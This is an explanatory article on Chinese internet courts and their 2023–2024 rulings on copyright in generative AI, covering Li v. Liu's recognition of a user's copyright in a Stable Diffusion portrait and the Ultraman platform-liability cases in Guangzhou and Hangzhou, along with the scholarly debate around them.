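# China's internet courts and their generative AI copyright rulings

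## Until November 2023: the three internet courts and the law they applied

China's internet courts are three trial courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, that hear set types of online dispute, largely through online proceedings. Between November 2023 and September 2024, each ruled on copyright and generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or other content on request. The Beijing court held that a person who generated a picture with Stable Diffusion, an image model, owned the copyright in it. The Guangzhou and Hangzhou courts held AI platforms liable for images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero character, but on different legal grounds. China's Copyright Law has no provision on AI, so the judges had to work with general copyright rules, two earlier rulings on machine-produced text and a new set of administrative measures.

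### How the courts work

The Hangzhou court opened on 18 August 2017. The Beijing court opened on 9 September 2018 and the Guangzhou court on 28 September, according to Huanqiu's *互联网司法* ("Internet justice"), a Chinese news report. Xinhua's *Internet courts in Beijing, Guangzhou to start operation this month* (2018) gives the official reasons: online disputes were increasing, e-commerce was booming in Beijing and Guangzhou, and the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, wanted to modernise the judicial system.

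The Beijing Internet Court, which had 35 judges, reported 34,263 new cases in its first year, of which 26,607 (77.7%) concerned copyright. Many were about pictures, films and television series, and image agencies were among the most frequent parties.

The Supreme People's Court set the procedure in rules that took effect on 7 September 2018, *最高人民法院关于互联网法院审理案件若干问题的规定* (2018). A plaintiff proves their identity online, receives an account on the court's litigation platform and files the complaint there. Within seven days the court must register the case, ask for corrections or reject it. It then contacts the defendant by phone, email or messaging account, and the defendant joins the case through the same platform. Both sides upload their evidence. If one side disputes the authenticity of electronic data, the judges examine how the data was generated, collected, stored and transmitted. They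 must accept the data if a party can prove its authenticity by technical means such as a trusted timestamp or a blockchain record.

Hearings take place by video. The judges can call the parties in to check an identity, an original document or a physical object, but this is uncommon. Huanqiu reported that the three courts had concluded 88,400 cases by the time of a December 2019 white paper, 80,800 of them entirely online. A hearing took 45 minutes on average and a case about 38 days. The Supreme People's Court later drew on this practice when it wrote online litigation rules for courts in general, according to China Daily's *The SPC Releases the Rules of Online Litigation of People’s Court* (2021).

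The 2018 rules gave the internet courts eleven classes of case, two of them on copyright. One covered disputes over who owns a work that first appeared on the internet. The other covered online infringement of works published or disseminated online, so a dispute over a pirated paperback would go to another court. The list applied until 1 November 2025, when new jurisdiction rules took effect, according to Huanqiu's *最高人民法院:调整完善互联网法院案件管辖范围*.

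### The weight of their judgments

The internet courts sit at the lowest level of the court system and hear cases at first instance. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2018 rules, copyright appeals from Beijing and Guangzhou go to the specialised intellectual property court in the same city. Appeals from Hangzhou go to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court.

An internet court's judgment binds the parties but not other courts, including the other two internet courts. Xu (2025) explains in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* that court rules forbade Chinese judges from openly citing earlier decisions until about 2010. Between then and May 2024, the Supreme People's Court selected only 229 "guiding cases", which all courts must "consult and follow" when the facts and legal issues are similar. Xu examined more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and found that even guiding cases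 do not bind courts in practice.

Since July 2020 judges must also search for similar cases in certain situations, for instance when no clear legal rule applies. The search runs through four tiers:

1. guiding cases
2. typical cases that the Supreme People's Court has published, and its own judgments
3. reference cases and judgments of the high court of the same province
4. judgments of the courts above the judge's own court, and of that court itself

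Judges may refer to cases in the lower three tiers but need not follow them. An ordinary judgment of the Beijing Internet Court falls in the fourth tier for that court's judges, but in none of the four for a judge in Hangzhou.

A typical case is a decided case that a court publishes as a model, and its weight depends on which court publishes it. When the Supreme People's Court publishes a trial court's ruling as a typical case, the ruling moves up to the second tier nationwide. Provincial high courts can also release cases for reference within their own territory (Conventus Law, 2020). A trial court that lists its own ruling as a typical case publicizes the ruling but does not raise its tier.

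The label also has no basis in statute. China Justice Observer's *What Do SPC's Typical Cases Do?* (2021) points out that the law empowers the Supreme People's Court to issue guiding cases but does not mention typical ones. The court had published more than 1,000 typical cases by 2021. The article summarises research by the legal scholar Xiang Li, who found that they have two main purposes, to show that courts are carrying out public policy and to give other courts rules to apply. Li thought the second purpose often failed, partly because the Supreme People's Court had drawn different rules from the same case at different times. It is safer to read the label as approval of a result than as a statement of law.

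### Works, authors and infringement

Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Copyright Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) defines a "work" as an original intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that can be expressed in some form. The article does not define "original". In practice, courts ask whether someone made the item independently and whether it shows that person's own choices. The field and form of AI output are rarely in doubt, so disputes are about intellectual achievement and originality.

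Under Article 11, the author is the natural person who creates the work. If people create a work under the auspices of a company or other organisation, representing its will and under its responsibility, the law deems the organisation to be the author. Software is neither a natural person nor an organisation. Under Article 12, the person named on a work is presumed to be its author unless there is proof to the contrary.

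Copyright is a bundle of separate rights, and a plaintiff has to say which of them the defendant infringed. Three matter for the later cases:

- The reproduction right is the exclusive right to make copies of a work, including by digitising it.
- The adaptation right is the exclusive right to change a work into a new, original one. A drawing that merely repeats a protected character is a copy. A drawing that keeps the character recognisable and adds original features of its own is an adaptation.
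- The right of online dissemination is the exclusive right to make a work available on a network at a time and place the user chooses. Actual downloads are not necessary, because access is enough.

Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a statutory exception commits direct infringement. Contributory infringement means helping someone else infringe when one knows, or should know, about the infringement. If the staff of a wallpaper website upload an illustrator's drawing of a cartoon fox without permission, the website's operator has infringed directly. If a visitor uploads it instead, the visitor is the direct infringer, and the operator is liable only if it knew or should have known about the infringement and failed to act.

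For online services, the details are in the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于审理侵害信息网络传播权民事纠纷案件适用法律若干问题的规定* (2020), the current version of rules that date from 2012. A service has no general duty to go looking for infringement by its users. It is also not at fault if it took reasonable and effective technical measures and still could not easily detect the infringement. In deciding whether it should have known, judges consider among other things:

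- how likely the service is to give rise to infringement, and how much control over information it ought to have
- how famous the work is and how obvious the infringement
- whether the service selected, edited or recommended the material
- whether it took reasonable preventive measures and had a convenient way to receive complaints

A service that earns money directly from infringing material owes a higher duty of care, though general advertising and service fees do not count. The drafters had in mind platforms that store or link to files from users. An image generator does not fit this description well, because the user supplies only a request and the platform's system produces the file.

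### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion is a neural network that has learned, from a very large number of captioned pictures, how to remove noise from an image. It starts a new picture from a grid of random values determined by a number called the seed. Another network converts the prompt, a text description of the desired picture, into numbers that guide the process. The model then estimates which part of the grid is noise, removes some of it, and repeats this perhaps 20 to 50 times until a clean picture remains. At each step it can make one estimate for the prompt and another for a negative prompt, which lists what to leave out, and push the result towards the first and away from the second. Users can set the number of steps, the size of the picture and the strength of the push. Identical software, inputs and seed will normally produce the same picture.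 Changing only the seed can alter the face, the pose and the composition, and the user cannot predict how before seeing the picture.

A LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a small add-on that makes a larger model produce a given character or style. Each layer of the larger model contains large tables of numbers, and ordinary retraining changes all of them. LoRA training keeps a table *W* fixed and learns two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*. Their product is added to *W*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a 1,000-by-8 *B* and an 8-by-1,000 *A* hold 16,000 in total. A hobbyist can therefore train a LoRA on a few pictures of one character and share the small file, which other people can load to draw that character reliably.

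### Two rulings on machine-produced text

Chinese courts first considered machine authorship in cases about written reports, before such image models existed. In September 2018 the Beijing Film Law Firm (Feilin in Chinese) published a report with 15 charts on film-industry litigation in Beijing. The next day the report appeared without the firm's name on Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by the search company Baidu. The firm sued Baidu, which argued that a legal database from the publisher Wolters Kluwer had generated the report automatically, so there was no work to protect.

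The judges tested this by having the firm's lawyer enter Baidu's chosen keywords in the database and click "Visualization", then comparing the results with the published report (Beijing Internet Court, *Civil Judgment (2018) Jing 0491 Min Chu No. 239*, 25 April 2019). The text was almost entirely different. The judges concluded that the firm had written it, and protected it as the work of an organisation. They refused to protect the charts, because anyone who puts the same data into conventional chart types will get much the same picture. Baidu claimed that it merely stored what users uploaded, but it gave no evidence of an uploader, so the judges treated Baidu itself as the provider. They ordered it to apologise and pay RMB 1,560, including RMB 560 in expenses.

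*Feilin v. Baidu* became known for what the judges said about the database's automatic output. They accepted that such output showed some originality in its selection and analysis of data, but denied that it was a work because a work still had to be created by a natural person. The developer had not entered the keywords or expressed any thoughts or feelings in the report, and the user had only entered keywords, so neither could sign as author. The judges did not want the output to be free for anyone to use, however, and gave the user certain "rights and interests" in it, short of copyright. They reasoned that the developer already earned fees from the software, while a user without any protection would have little reason to circulate the result. The firm had not published any of this automatic output, so the refusal to treat it as a work did not decide who won.

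A member of the Beijing court still drew this distinction after the case, in training slides for the National Judges College. The slides, *Copyrightability of AI-generated Content* (Yan, 2021), pair "work" with copyright and an author, and mere "content" with an interest for the developer and user.

On 24 December 2019, eight months after the Beijing ruling, an ordinary trial court in Shenzhen's Nanshan District ruled that copyright protected an article generated by software. The internet company Tencent had used a program called Dreamwriter to produce a stock market report within two minutes of the close of trading, and another company, Yingxun, copied it onto its own website the same day. According to the case summary from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a Tencent team had prepared the data, set the conditions that triggered an article, chosen the templates and trained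 the proofreading algorithm. The judges counted this preparation as part of the creation. They said that an ordinary author makes such choices while writing, and that making them earlier, as the Tencent team had, did not affect originality. The court treated the article as Tencent's work as an organisation and ordered Yingxun to pay compensation, as SLW's *Shenzhen Court Rules AI-Generated Articles are Entitled to Copyright Protection* reports.

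The two courts disagreed less than it may seem. Lee (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Cases in China*, argues that both protected text that people had written with the help of AI. That fits the outcomes, and both courts looked for human choices behind the text. But the Nanshan court protected wording that no person had typed, which the Beijing court said it would not do. The facts of the cases explain much of this difference. At Tencent, one team chose the templates and data and also ran the program. With the Wolters Kluwer database, the developer had set the templates and the user added a few search terms, and the Beijing judges assessed each contribution separately. Neither court had to consider a user who writes a long prompt, adjusts the settings and tries again.

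### The Interim Measures

China's first rules specifically for generative AI services, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven central government agencies, led by the internet regulator, issued them. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. A "provider" is anyone who uses the technology to offer such a service, including through a programming interface, so a company that builds a website on someone else's model can count as a provider.

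Several of the duties concern copyright. Article 4 requires providers and users to respect intellectual property rights. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced data and foundation models in training and not to infringe others' intellectual property. Neither Article 7 nor the Copyright Law settles whether training on a protected picture requires the owner's permission. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the permitted uses of works but does not name model training.

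Other duties concern the model's output. Providers must label generated images and video (Article 12) and give the public an accessible way to complain (Article 15). The Guangzhou court would use these two duties in 2024 to judge a platform's care. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for example, by further training), and report to the authorities.

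Article 9 is harder to apply in a copyright case. It makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", which suggests that they supply the pictures themselves and could infringe directly. Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, objects that China's AI rules never clearly separate providing content from providing a service, and would keep generative platforms under the rules for service providers. Article 9 does not settle the point, since a regulator can hold a company responsible for content without deciding who copied what under the Copyright Law. Regulators also impose the penalties in the Measures, which range from warnings to suspension of the service. A copyright owner who wanted damages still had to sue under the general law.

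## November 2023: Beijing recognises copyright in an AI-generated image

The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu*, case (2023) Jing 0491 Min Chu No. 11279, was the first Chinese judgment on copyright in an AI-generated picture. Three judges heard the case online on 24 August 2023, nine days after the Interim Measures took effect, and ruled on 27 November. Under the Copyright Law, they had to decide whether a user who works through prompts and settings is the author of the result, a question the two earlier cases had left open.

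### The portrait and the poem

On 24 February 2023 Li Yunkai used Stable Diffusion to generate a photograph-like portrait of a young woman in evening light. Two days later he posted it with five other pictures on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. He called the post "Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze" (春风送来了温柔) and tagged it as AI illustration. On 2 March a blogger named Liu, who had about 46,000 followers, published a poem on Baijiahao and used Li's portrait as the first of five illustrations.

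Xiaohongshu adds a watermark with its own name and the user's number to downloaded pictures. Liu's copy had no watermark. Liu said the picture came from an internet search, but could not name the source or remember whether it had a watermark. The judges presumed from this that Liu had removed the watermark.

Li sued for infringement of the rights of online dissemination and attribution (an author's right to be named on the work). He asked for an apology and 5,000 yuan. Liu replied that the post was not commercial, that its main content was the poem, and that AI pictures were cheap. One online seller offered more than 12,000 AI pictures of women for 9.9 yuan.

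The judges found that Liu had infringed both rights. Although the platform had assigned the user number and added the watermark, the number identified Li and he had adopted it as his signature. The judges had no reliable evidence of Li's loss, Liu's profit or a comparable licence fee, so they set damages at the statutory minimum of 500 yuan. Liu also had to post an apology on Baijiahao for at least 24 hours and pay the court fee of 50 yuan.

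Neither side appealed, according to the Beijing Internet Court's September 2025 summary, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. Li gave up the 500 yuan. He told the media that he had wanted a clear criterion for when an AI picture is an original work (Global Times, *Landmark legal battle concludes, but debate over AI-generated content copyright persists*, 2024).

### How Li made the picture

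Li gave the court a video in which he repeated the process. He first downloaded a ready-made Stable Diffusion package through a link under an online tutorial. He then got a base model and a LoRA from another user's article. The base model, AsiaFacemix, was tuned for realistic portraits of Asian women, and the LoRA was named after girls in *hanfu*, traditional Han Chinese dress.

In his prompt, Li requested a realistic, high-quality colour photograph. He described the subject's face, eyes and hair, set the scene outdoors in the light before sunset, and named film stock, lens and grain effects. His negative prompt excluded drawings, cartoons and common faults such as malformed hands and blur. Lin (2025), in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*, counts 20 terms in the first prompt and 120 in the negative one. Li wrote only the first negative term, a bracketed group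 of words to exclude drawings and computer graphics. He copied the other 119 from a forum, and many were duplicates.

He then set the number of steps to 33, the height to 768 pixels, the guidance strength to 9 and the seed to 2692150200, and clicked "generate". He got from the first picture to the one in dispute by making three changes, one at a time, and keeping everything else the same.

| Picture | Change | What the change does |
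|---|---|---|
| First | None | Uses the models, prompts and settings above |
| Second | LoRA weight set to 0.75 | Scales the add-on's influence, so that a layer uses *W* + 0.75*BA* |
| Third | Seed lowered by one, to 2692150199 | Starts from a different grid of random values |
| Fourth, in dispute | Nine terms added to the prompt, on mood, pose, gaze and quality among other things | Alters the text that guides every step |

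### The judges' reasoning

The portrait looked like an ordinary photograph or painting, so the judges readily accepted that it belonged to the field of art and had a form of expression. The remaining requirements in Article 3 were intellectual achievement and originality.

The judges held that an intellectual achievement must reflect a natural person's intellectual input. They found this input throughout the process, from Li's first idea to his final choice. He had designed how the figure would appear, chosen and ordered the prompt words, set the parameters and picked the picture that met his expectations. In their view, the model worked more like a person with learned skills, drawing the lines and filling in the colours for the user, than like a tool that looked up existing pictures or combined elements its designer had prepared.

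The judges held that originality excludes "mechanical" results, where anyone who follows the same formula ends up with the same thing. Under the ruling, courts must decide case by case whether an AI picture meets this standard. A user shows more personal expression the more the request differs from other people's and the more specifically it describes the picture's elements and composition.

The judges conceded that the model had, for the most part, "drawn" the lines and colours. They found Li's personal expression in his design of the figure through prompts, his arrangement of the composition through parameters, and his revisions after seeing the first result. At the hearing Li changed individual words or settings and obtained different pictures, which persuaded the judges that the result was not mechanical. This is weak evidence, because changing only the seed also gives a different picture,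 even if the user picks the new seed at random. The demonstration proved that the output depends on the inputs, but not that Li had decided what the picture would look like.

The judges classified the portrait as a work of fine art, a category that covers art made of lines and colours with aesthetic meaning. As a fallback, Li had invoked the law's open category of "other intellectual achievements". The judges held that courts should use that category only when no named category fits.

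The court then considered who the author was. Under Article 11, the model could not be the author. Its designers did not qualify either, because they had put their intellectual effort into the tool and had neither intended this picture nor fixed its content in advance. They also claimed no rights in the model's output under their licence. The court found that Li was the author because he had set up the model for his own purpose and selected the final picture. In *Feilin v. Baidu*, the same court had denied authorship to a software user, but that user had only entered keywords.

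The judges also said that good faith and the public's right to know require an author to state clearly which AI technology or model they used. Li's "AI illustration" tag met this requirement. The judges did not say whether an author who hides the use of AI would lose any rights.

### Zhu Ge's policy reason

The judges also argued on policy grounds that copyright exists to encourage creation, so it should encourage people to create with the newest tools. They wrote that technology has gradually taken over human work, but that a smartphone photograph still receives protection if it shows the photographer's original input.

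Zhu Ge, the presiding judge, gave the same reason in a lecture that the South China Morning Post reported in *Why a Chinese court's landmark decision ...* (2024). Zhu said that if nothing people made with AI models could count as art, "this would deal a blow to the industry".

Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, reject this argument. They think copyright law should avoid obstructing creation but should not try to motivate it, and that special encouragement for one industry puts others at a disadvantage. They cite the copyright scholar Wang Qian's observation that the American AI industry does not seem to have suffered from the lack of copyright in purely prompted output. Cao (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, adds that AI companies seldom seek copyright in what their models produce and worry more about liability for training and output.

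Jiang Ge, a legal scholar who supports protection, replies that the freedom to copy unprotected output will be worth little, because the public often cannot tell which pictures, or which parts of them, are AI-generated, and cautious people will avoid them all. If so, the public loses less when courts grant copyright, but this does not show that users need the incentive. Liu's price evidence suggests that they did not, because people were already generating portraits by the thousand and selling them for almost nothing before any Chinese court had recognised copyright in one.

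### Who decides what the picture looks like?

Chinese scholars are divided on whether a user like Li is an author. Cui Guobin, Jiang Ge and Zhang Kaiye support user authorship, on different theories. Wang Qian, Li Chen, Cao, Wan and Li Yalan oppose it for output made from prompts alone. Cao concedes that support for user authorship seems to be growing in China. Lin, who draws largely on international literature, finds that academic opinion is mostly against it.

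Much of the dispute is over the word "directly". The regulations that implement the Copyright Law define creation as intellectual activity that "directly" produces a work, and they exclude people who only give advice or other help. Wan and Li Yalan divide the making of an AI picture into three decisions. The user decides on the prompt, the model decides on the output, and the user decides whether to keep it. They argue that the second decision determines the picture, and that keeping the picture doesn't make the user its author, just as choosing to print a book doesn't make a publisher its author. In their view, a longer prompt is still a request, only a more specific one.

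The judges had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that a client who describes a painting to an artist is not normally its author, because the artist draws it. But they reasoned that an artist has a will and makes their own choices, while a model has no will and no legal standing, so only the user could be the author. Ruling out the model does not prove that Li is the author, since a picture may have no author. Wan and Li Yalan give the example of the uncopyrighted picture that a macaque took of itself after grabbing a photographer's camera.

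Jiang Ge offers a better defence by arguing that courts should ask whether the person contributed enough, not weigh that contribution against the machine's. An author's tools also shape ordinary works, and nobody denies those works protection for that reason. Wan and Li Yalan answer that a model, unlike a pen, adds many choices of its own.

An earlier Chinese case weakens the comparison with a publisher. In *Gao v. Youku*, according to Lin, the plaintiffs sent up a camera on a balloon, let it record automatically and picked frames from the video. The appeal court found enough originality in their choice of time, place and settings and in their selection and editing of the frames. In 2020 a senior judge of the Supreme People's Court cited the case at a WIPO meeting to explain China's approach to AI-generated content. Selection afterwards can therefore count as part of creation in China, at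 least together with earlier choices, although the camera in this case recorded a real landscape.

### Prompts, ideas and the camera

Copyright protects an author's expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Cao argues that a prompt counts as an idea because it describes elements and styles in words, while a picture consists of lines and colours. Cao relies on Li Chen, who holds that creating a work means using the "language" of that kind of work. On this view, the plaintiff, Li, did not create the picture because he only described it in words.

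The comparison with photography was meant to meet this objection. Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, tests it against *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the American case that established copyright in photographs. Napoleon Sarony had arranged Oscar Wilde's pose, costume, background and lighting before photographing him. The US Supreme Court held that Sarony had given visible form to his own conception before the camera recorded it. Zhang Jinping draws two conditions from the case: the conception must already be visible, and the machine must record it faithfully. Li met neither condition, because his conception was in words and Stable Diffusion converted it into a picture using patterns learned from other pictures. Zhang Jinping therefore rejects the simple camera analogy, although he wants users to be able to own their output.

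Zhang Jinping, who opposed such protection in 2023 and later changed his mind, would repair the analogy with three conditions:

- The user must describe the key expressive elements of the picture. Not every detail is necessary, since a portrait photographer does not direct the sitter's fingernails either.
- The user must exercise reasonable control, so that these elements actually appear in the result because of the user's efforts. One detailed prompt and one output would not prove this.
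- The user must keep a record of the process as evidence. Such records became important in later cases, including one about a cat pendant.

This answers the objection about ideas better than the judgment does. A prompt alone is an idea, but a user who keeps correcting the output until the chosen elements appear has also influenced the expression. Whether that influence is "direct" enough is a question of degree, which a court can answer only by looking at what the user did.

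### Control and chance in Li's steps

Zhang, Fan and Guo (2025), in *Digital Alchemy*, also treat AI as a tool and propose testing both the originality of the result and the degree of human control. Li's record makes such a test possible because it shows each change separately.

Li's choice of base model and LoRA strongly affected the look of the portrait, and he could foresee in which direction. But other people had made both files, and anyone could download them. Li put this choice first in his argument, though the judges did not list it among his contributions. His main prompt specified the subject, the light and the film style, but left the exact face, the way the hair fell and the background to the model. The negative prompt adds little to his contribution, because he copied nearly all of it and most of its terms only guard against common defects.

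The judges credited Li with arranging the composition through parameters, but the record supports this for only one parameter, the height. Li explained that he had learned by experiment which proportions tend to produce a close-up, a half-length or a full-length portrait. The number of steps and the guidance strength affect the finish and how closely the picture follows the prompt. The LoRA weight gave him some control over the style, since he could see the first picture and adjust the strength of the add-on.

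Lowering the seed by one changed the image randomly, rather than slightly adjusting Li's instructions. Li could only look at the result and decide whether to continue from there.

The last step is the best evidence of Li's control over the image. He kept the seed and all the settings, and added words to change a picture he had already seen. Asking for the subject to look at the camera has a fairly predictable effect, though the effect of a word such as "elegant" depends more on the model. Zhang Jinping writes that Li revised his prompt three times, but the judgment records only one such revision, so the evidence of control is weaker than Zhang's account suggests.

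Li therefore controlled the general plan and made one informed correction. The model and the seed supplied much of what distinguishes his portrait from others that fit the same description. Li's contribution may be enough to stop someone from copying the whole picture, as Liu did, but it is a poor basis for a claim against a similar portrait. The judges did not have to define the limits of Li's copyright.

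Scholars disagree about where those limits should lie. Jiang Ge would let a user sue over an exact copy without proving that the prompts were original expression, but would require that proof if the other picture were merely similar. Wan and Li Yalan object that this abandons the originality requirement, which applies to exact copies too. Zhang Jinping would protect only what the user arranged and exclude details the user did not foresee. Applied strictly to Li's portrait, this rule might leave little more than the idea of a young woman photographed before sunset.

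Lin avoids the problem by defending the result on another ground. Lin argues that Chinese law should require only an aesthetic effect in works of fine art, provided that a person has refined the AI's first output. Li would easily meet that test, but so would almost anyone who makes one adjustment to an attractive picture. The judges applied a stricter test by requiring personal expression.

### The position in the United States

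The US Copyright Office would probably not register Li's portrait on the strength of his prompts. In a January 2025 report, which Cao summarises, the Office concluded that even detailed prompts convey unprotected ideas and do not give users enough control over the output, and that choosing one output from several does not make the user an author. It also treated the variation in pictures from identical prompts as a sign of "a lack of human control" (quoted by Zhang and colleagues). The Office had earlier refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, for which Jason Allen said he had entered 624 prompts, and Allen's lawsuit over the refusal was still pending when Cao wrote in February 2026. The Office does accept human work on top of AI output, and in January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because its maker had selected and arranged many generated fragments into one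 composition. Wan and Li Yalan report that by July 2026 the Office had registered hundreds of works with both human and machine contributions, but still did not register output that came from prompts alone.

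## 2024: Guangzhou and Hangzhou hold AI platforms liable for Ultraman images

*Li v. Liu* decided who owned a generated picture, while two cases in 2024 concerned generated pictures that copied someone else's character. Shanghai Character License Administrative Co. (SCLA) brought both. It held an exclusive Chinese licence for the Ultraman series from the Japanese owner, Tsuburaya Productions, with the right to sue infringers. In each case SCLA claimed 300,000 yuan and won a small part of it.

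### Guangzhou: a built-in generator

The defendant in case (2024) Yue 0192 Min Chu No. 113 ran a website that the judgment calls "Tab". It offered a chatbot and, for paying members, a picture generator. According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024), the site generated pictures by connecting to another company's model through a programming interface. The judgment does not name that company, and SCLA did not sue it.

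SCLA tried the generator in late December 2023. Wu Nan (2025) reports in *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察* that the prompt "Generate Ultraman" produced a picture that matched the character, a request for Ultraman with long hair produced the same figure with long hair, and a third prompt produced Ultraman in an illustrated style. Bird & Bird note that some American defendants accuse plaintiffs of "hacking" models with carefully crafted prompts. That would be hard to argue here, because SCLA had done little more than type the character's name.

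The Guangzhou court ruled on 8 February 2024, just over a month after SCLA filed the case. The judges compared ten of the pictures with Ultraman Tiga, one of the series' heroes. They found that three infringed the reproduction right. These had the same egg-shaped eyes, line from forehead to mouth and striped, V-shaped chest armour as Tiga. The other seven infringed the adaptation right because they kept some of Tiga's features but added new ones, such as an illustrated style or parts of other cartoon characters. KWM's *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* mentions the long-haired picture in its account of reproduction, although long hair is also a new feature, which suggests adaptation.

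The judges did not rule on the right of online dissemination because they had already dealt with the same conduct under the other two rights. Some English accounts, including Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, list this right as infringed too, but KWM, Bird & Bird and Wu Nan report that the court left it undecided.

Copying also requires access to the original. The judges presumed that the operator had access because Ultraman is famous in China and easy to watch online. Wu Nan asks whose access should count, since the operator had not trained the model. The trainer's access seems more relevant. The distinction hardly matters in this case, because a model could not draw Tiga's costume from his name alone unless it had learned from pictures of him.

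### The duty of care

The operator argued that the model's supplier was responsible. The judges rejected this because the operator counted as a provider under Article 22 of the Interim Measures, even though it used another company's model. The operator therefore had to stop the infringing output.

For damages, the judges also required fault. They derived a duty of care from the Interim Measures and found that the operator had breached it in three ways:

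- It had no complaints channel, which Article 15 requires, so copyright owners could not easily report infringing pictures.
- It had not warned users, in its terms of service or elsewhere, against infringing other people's rights. The judges based this duty on Article 4 and reasoned that users may not understand the risk.
- It had not labelled the pictures as AI-generated, as Article 12 requires. The judges held that labels protect copyright owners as well as the public, because an owner who can recognise AI output can respond to it better.

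These breaches are only loosely connected to the copying. A label or a complaints form would not have prevented the first Ultraman picture, and a warning would have made no difference to SCLA, which was collecting evidence. Jiang and Wu (2024) argue in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence* that the court's focus on the duty of care had a practical advantage, because it shifted the burden of proof on causation to the defendant and avoided the problems of evidence that European and American courts face.

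### The Guangzhou order and award

After receiving the court papers, the operator blocked prompts that contained "Ultraman", but at the trial the prompt "Tiga" alone still produced similar pictures. The judges therefore ordered the operator to take further technical measures. Under the standard they set, as described in HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies*, users may still use Ultraman-related prompts normally, but the results must not be substantially similar to the protected works.

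SCLA had also asked the court to order the operator to delete Ultraman material from its training data. The judges refused because the operator had not trained the model.

The judges awarded 10,000 yuan, including SCLA's expenses. The evidence established neither SCLA's loss nor the operator's profit, so they weighed the character's fame, the partly effective filter, the limited reach of a members' service and the cost of collecting evidence. They also wrote that "it is unwise to overburden service providers with duties" while the industry is young, in a translation quoted in Ghosh's *Ultrainfringing* (2024). The ruling had taken effect by 27 February, according to Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* (2024).

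### Hangzhou: models trained by users

SCLA filed the second case, (2024) Zhe 0192 Min Chu No. 1587, on 20 February 2024, twelve days after it won in Guangzhou. The defendant was Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, whose platform YaoWang's *News Release* (2025) calls Tentacle AI. The platform let its users train models as well as generate pictures. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe what the users did:

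1. A user uploaded Ultraman pictures, chose one of the platform's base models and adjusted the training settings.
2. The training produced an Ultraman LoRA.
3. The user published the LoRA on the platform or shared a link to it. Its cover and sample pictures showed Ultraman.
4. Other users combined the LoRA with a base model, entered a prompt and generated new Ultraman pictures, which they could publish or download.

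SCLA accused Shuimu of infringing the right of online dissemination and of unfair competition. Shuimu replied that it had only integrated open-source models and that users had supplied all the training pictures. It relied on the "safe harbour" rules, which limit an online service's liability for its users' uploads.

On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou court held that Shuimu had not infringed directly. Users' commands had determined the content and its audience. Shuimu had neither uploaded the reference pictures nor published the results, and there was no evidence that it had conspired with users. The judges accepted that a generative platform could infringe directly if it performed a protected act itself.

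The Hangzhou courts did find Shuimu liable for contributory infringement. Shuimu had no general duty to check users' training pictures or output in advance, so SCLA had to show that the company was at fault for specific infringements. The Hangzhou Internet Court published an account of the case on 10 February 2025, and China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* summarises why Shuimu should have known about the infringement.

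Some of these factors would apply to any online platform. Ultraman was famous, and infringing pictures and LoRAs appeared on the homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works". Shuimu earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models. It had also adapted the open-source models for particular uses, so the judges expected it to understand those uses better than the original developers did.

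The judges accepted that a provider normally cannot identify or control what users will generate, because the results are random. An Ultraman LoRA, however, reproduces the character reliably, and anyone on the platform could reuse it. This made infringement easier to foresee and prevent.

Shuimu stated in its user agreement that it would not review uploads. After SCLA sued, Shuimu blocked some content and began intellectual property checks, which convinced the judges that it could have acted earlier. The finding of fault is persuasive mainly because Shuimu displayed Ultraman under "IP Works" on its homepage, which gave it good reason to notice the character.

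The judges ordered Shuimu to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs, stop offering the LoRAs and take effective preventive measures. They awarded 30,000 yuan, including expenses.

### Unfair competition and the appeal

The Hangzhou court found copyright infringement, so it saw no need to apply the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits dishonest business practices. SCLA appealed, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling in case (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong No. 10332. Song and Wang date the appeal judgment to 20 December 2024, but CMS, Hogan Lovells, and Ma and colleagues give 30 December, which is probably correct.

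On appeal, SCLA based its unfair competition claim partly on 18 pictures and models that resembled Ultraman only loosely. According to Hogan Lovells, the appeal judges held that the claim still rested on SCLA's copyright and belonged under the Copyright Law. Because the competition law is supplementary, SCLA could not use it to have the same infringement judged twice. The judges also found that the platform produced Ultraman only when users supplied Ultraman material, and that its business model was not designed to gain an unfair advantage.

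The trial judges treated the measures Shuimu took after it was sued as proof that it could have prevented the infringement, while the appeal judges treated them as a sign of good faith. These positions are compatible, since a company can be careless without being dishonest. The appeal was mainly about unfair competition, so it tested the trial court's reasoning on copyright only to a limited extent.

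### What the courts said about training data

Neither court decided whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted pictures without permission. The question did not arise in Guangzhou because the company that had trained the model was not a party to the case.

Commentators often read the Hangzhou ruling differently. Ma and colleagues write that the court recognised data input and training as "fair use", meaning use that the law permits without the owner's consent. CMS calls it the first Chinese judgment to do so. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025), a Chinese journal article, contrasts the ruling with an American one against fair use.

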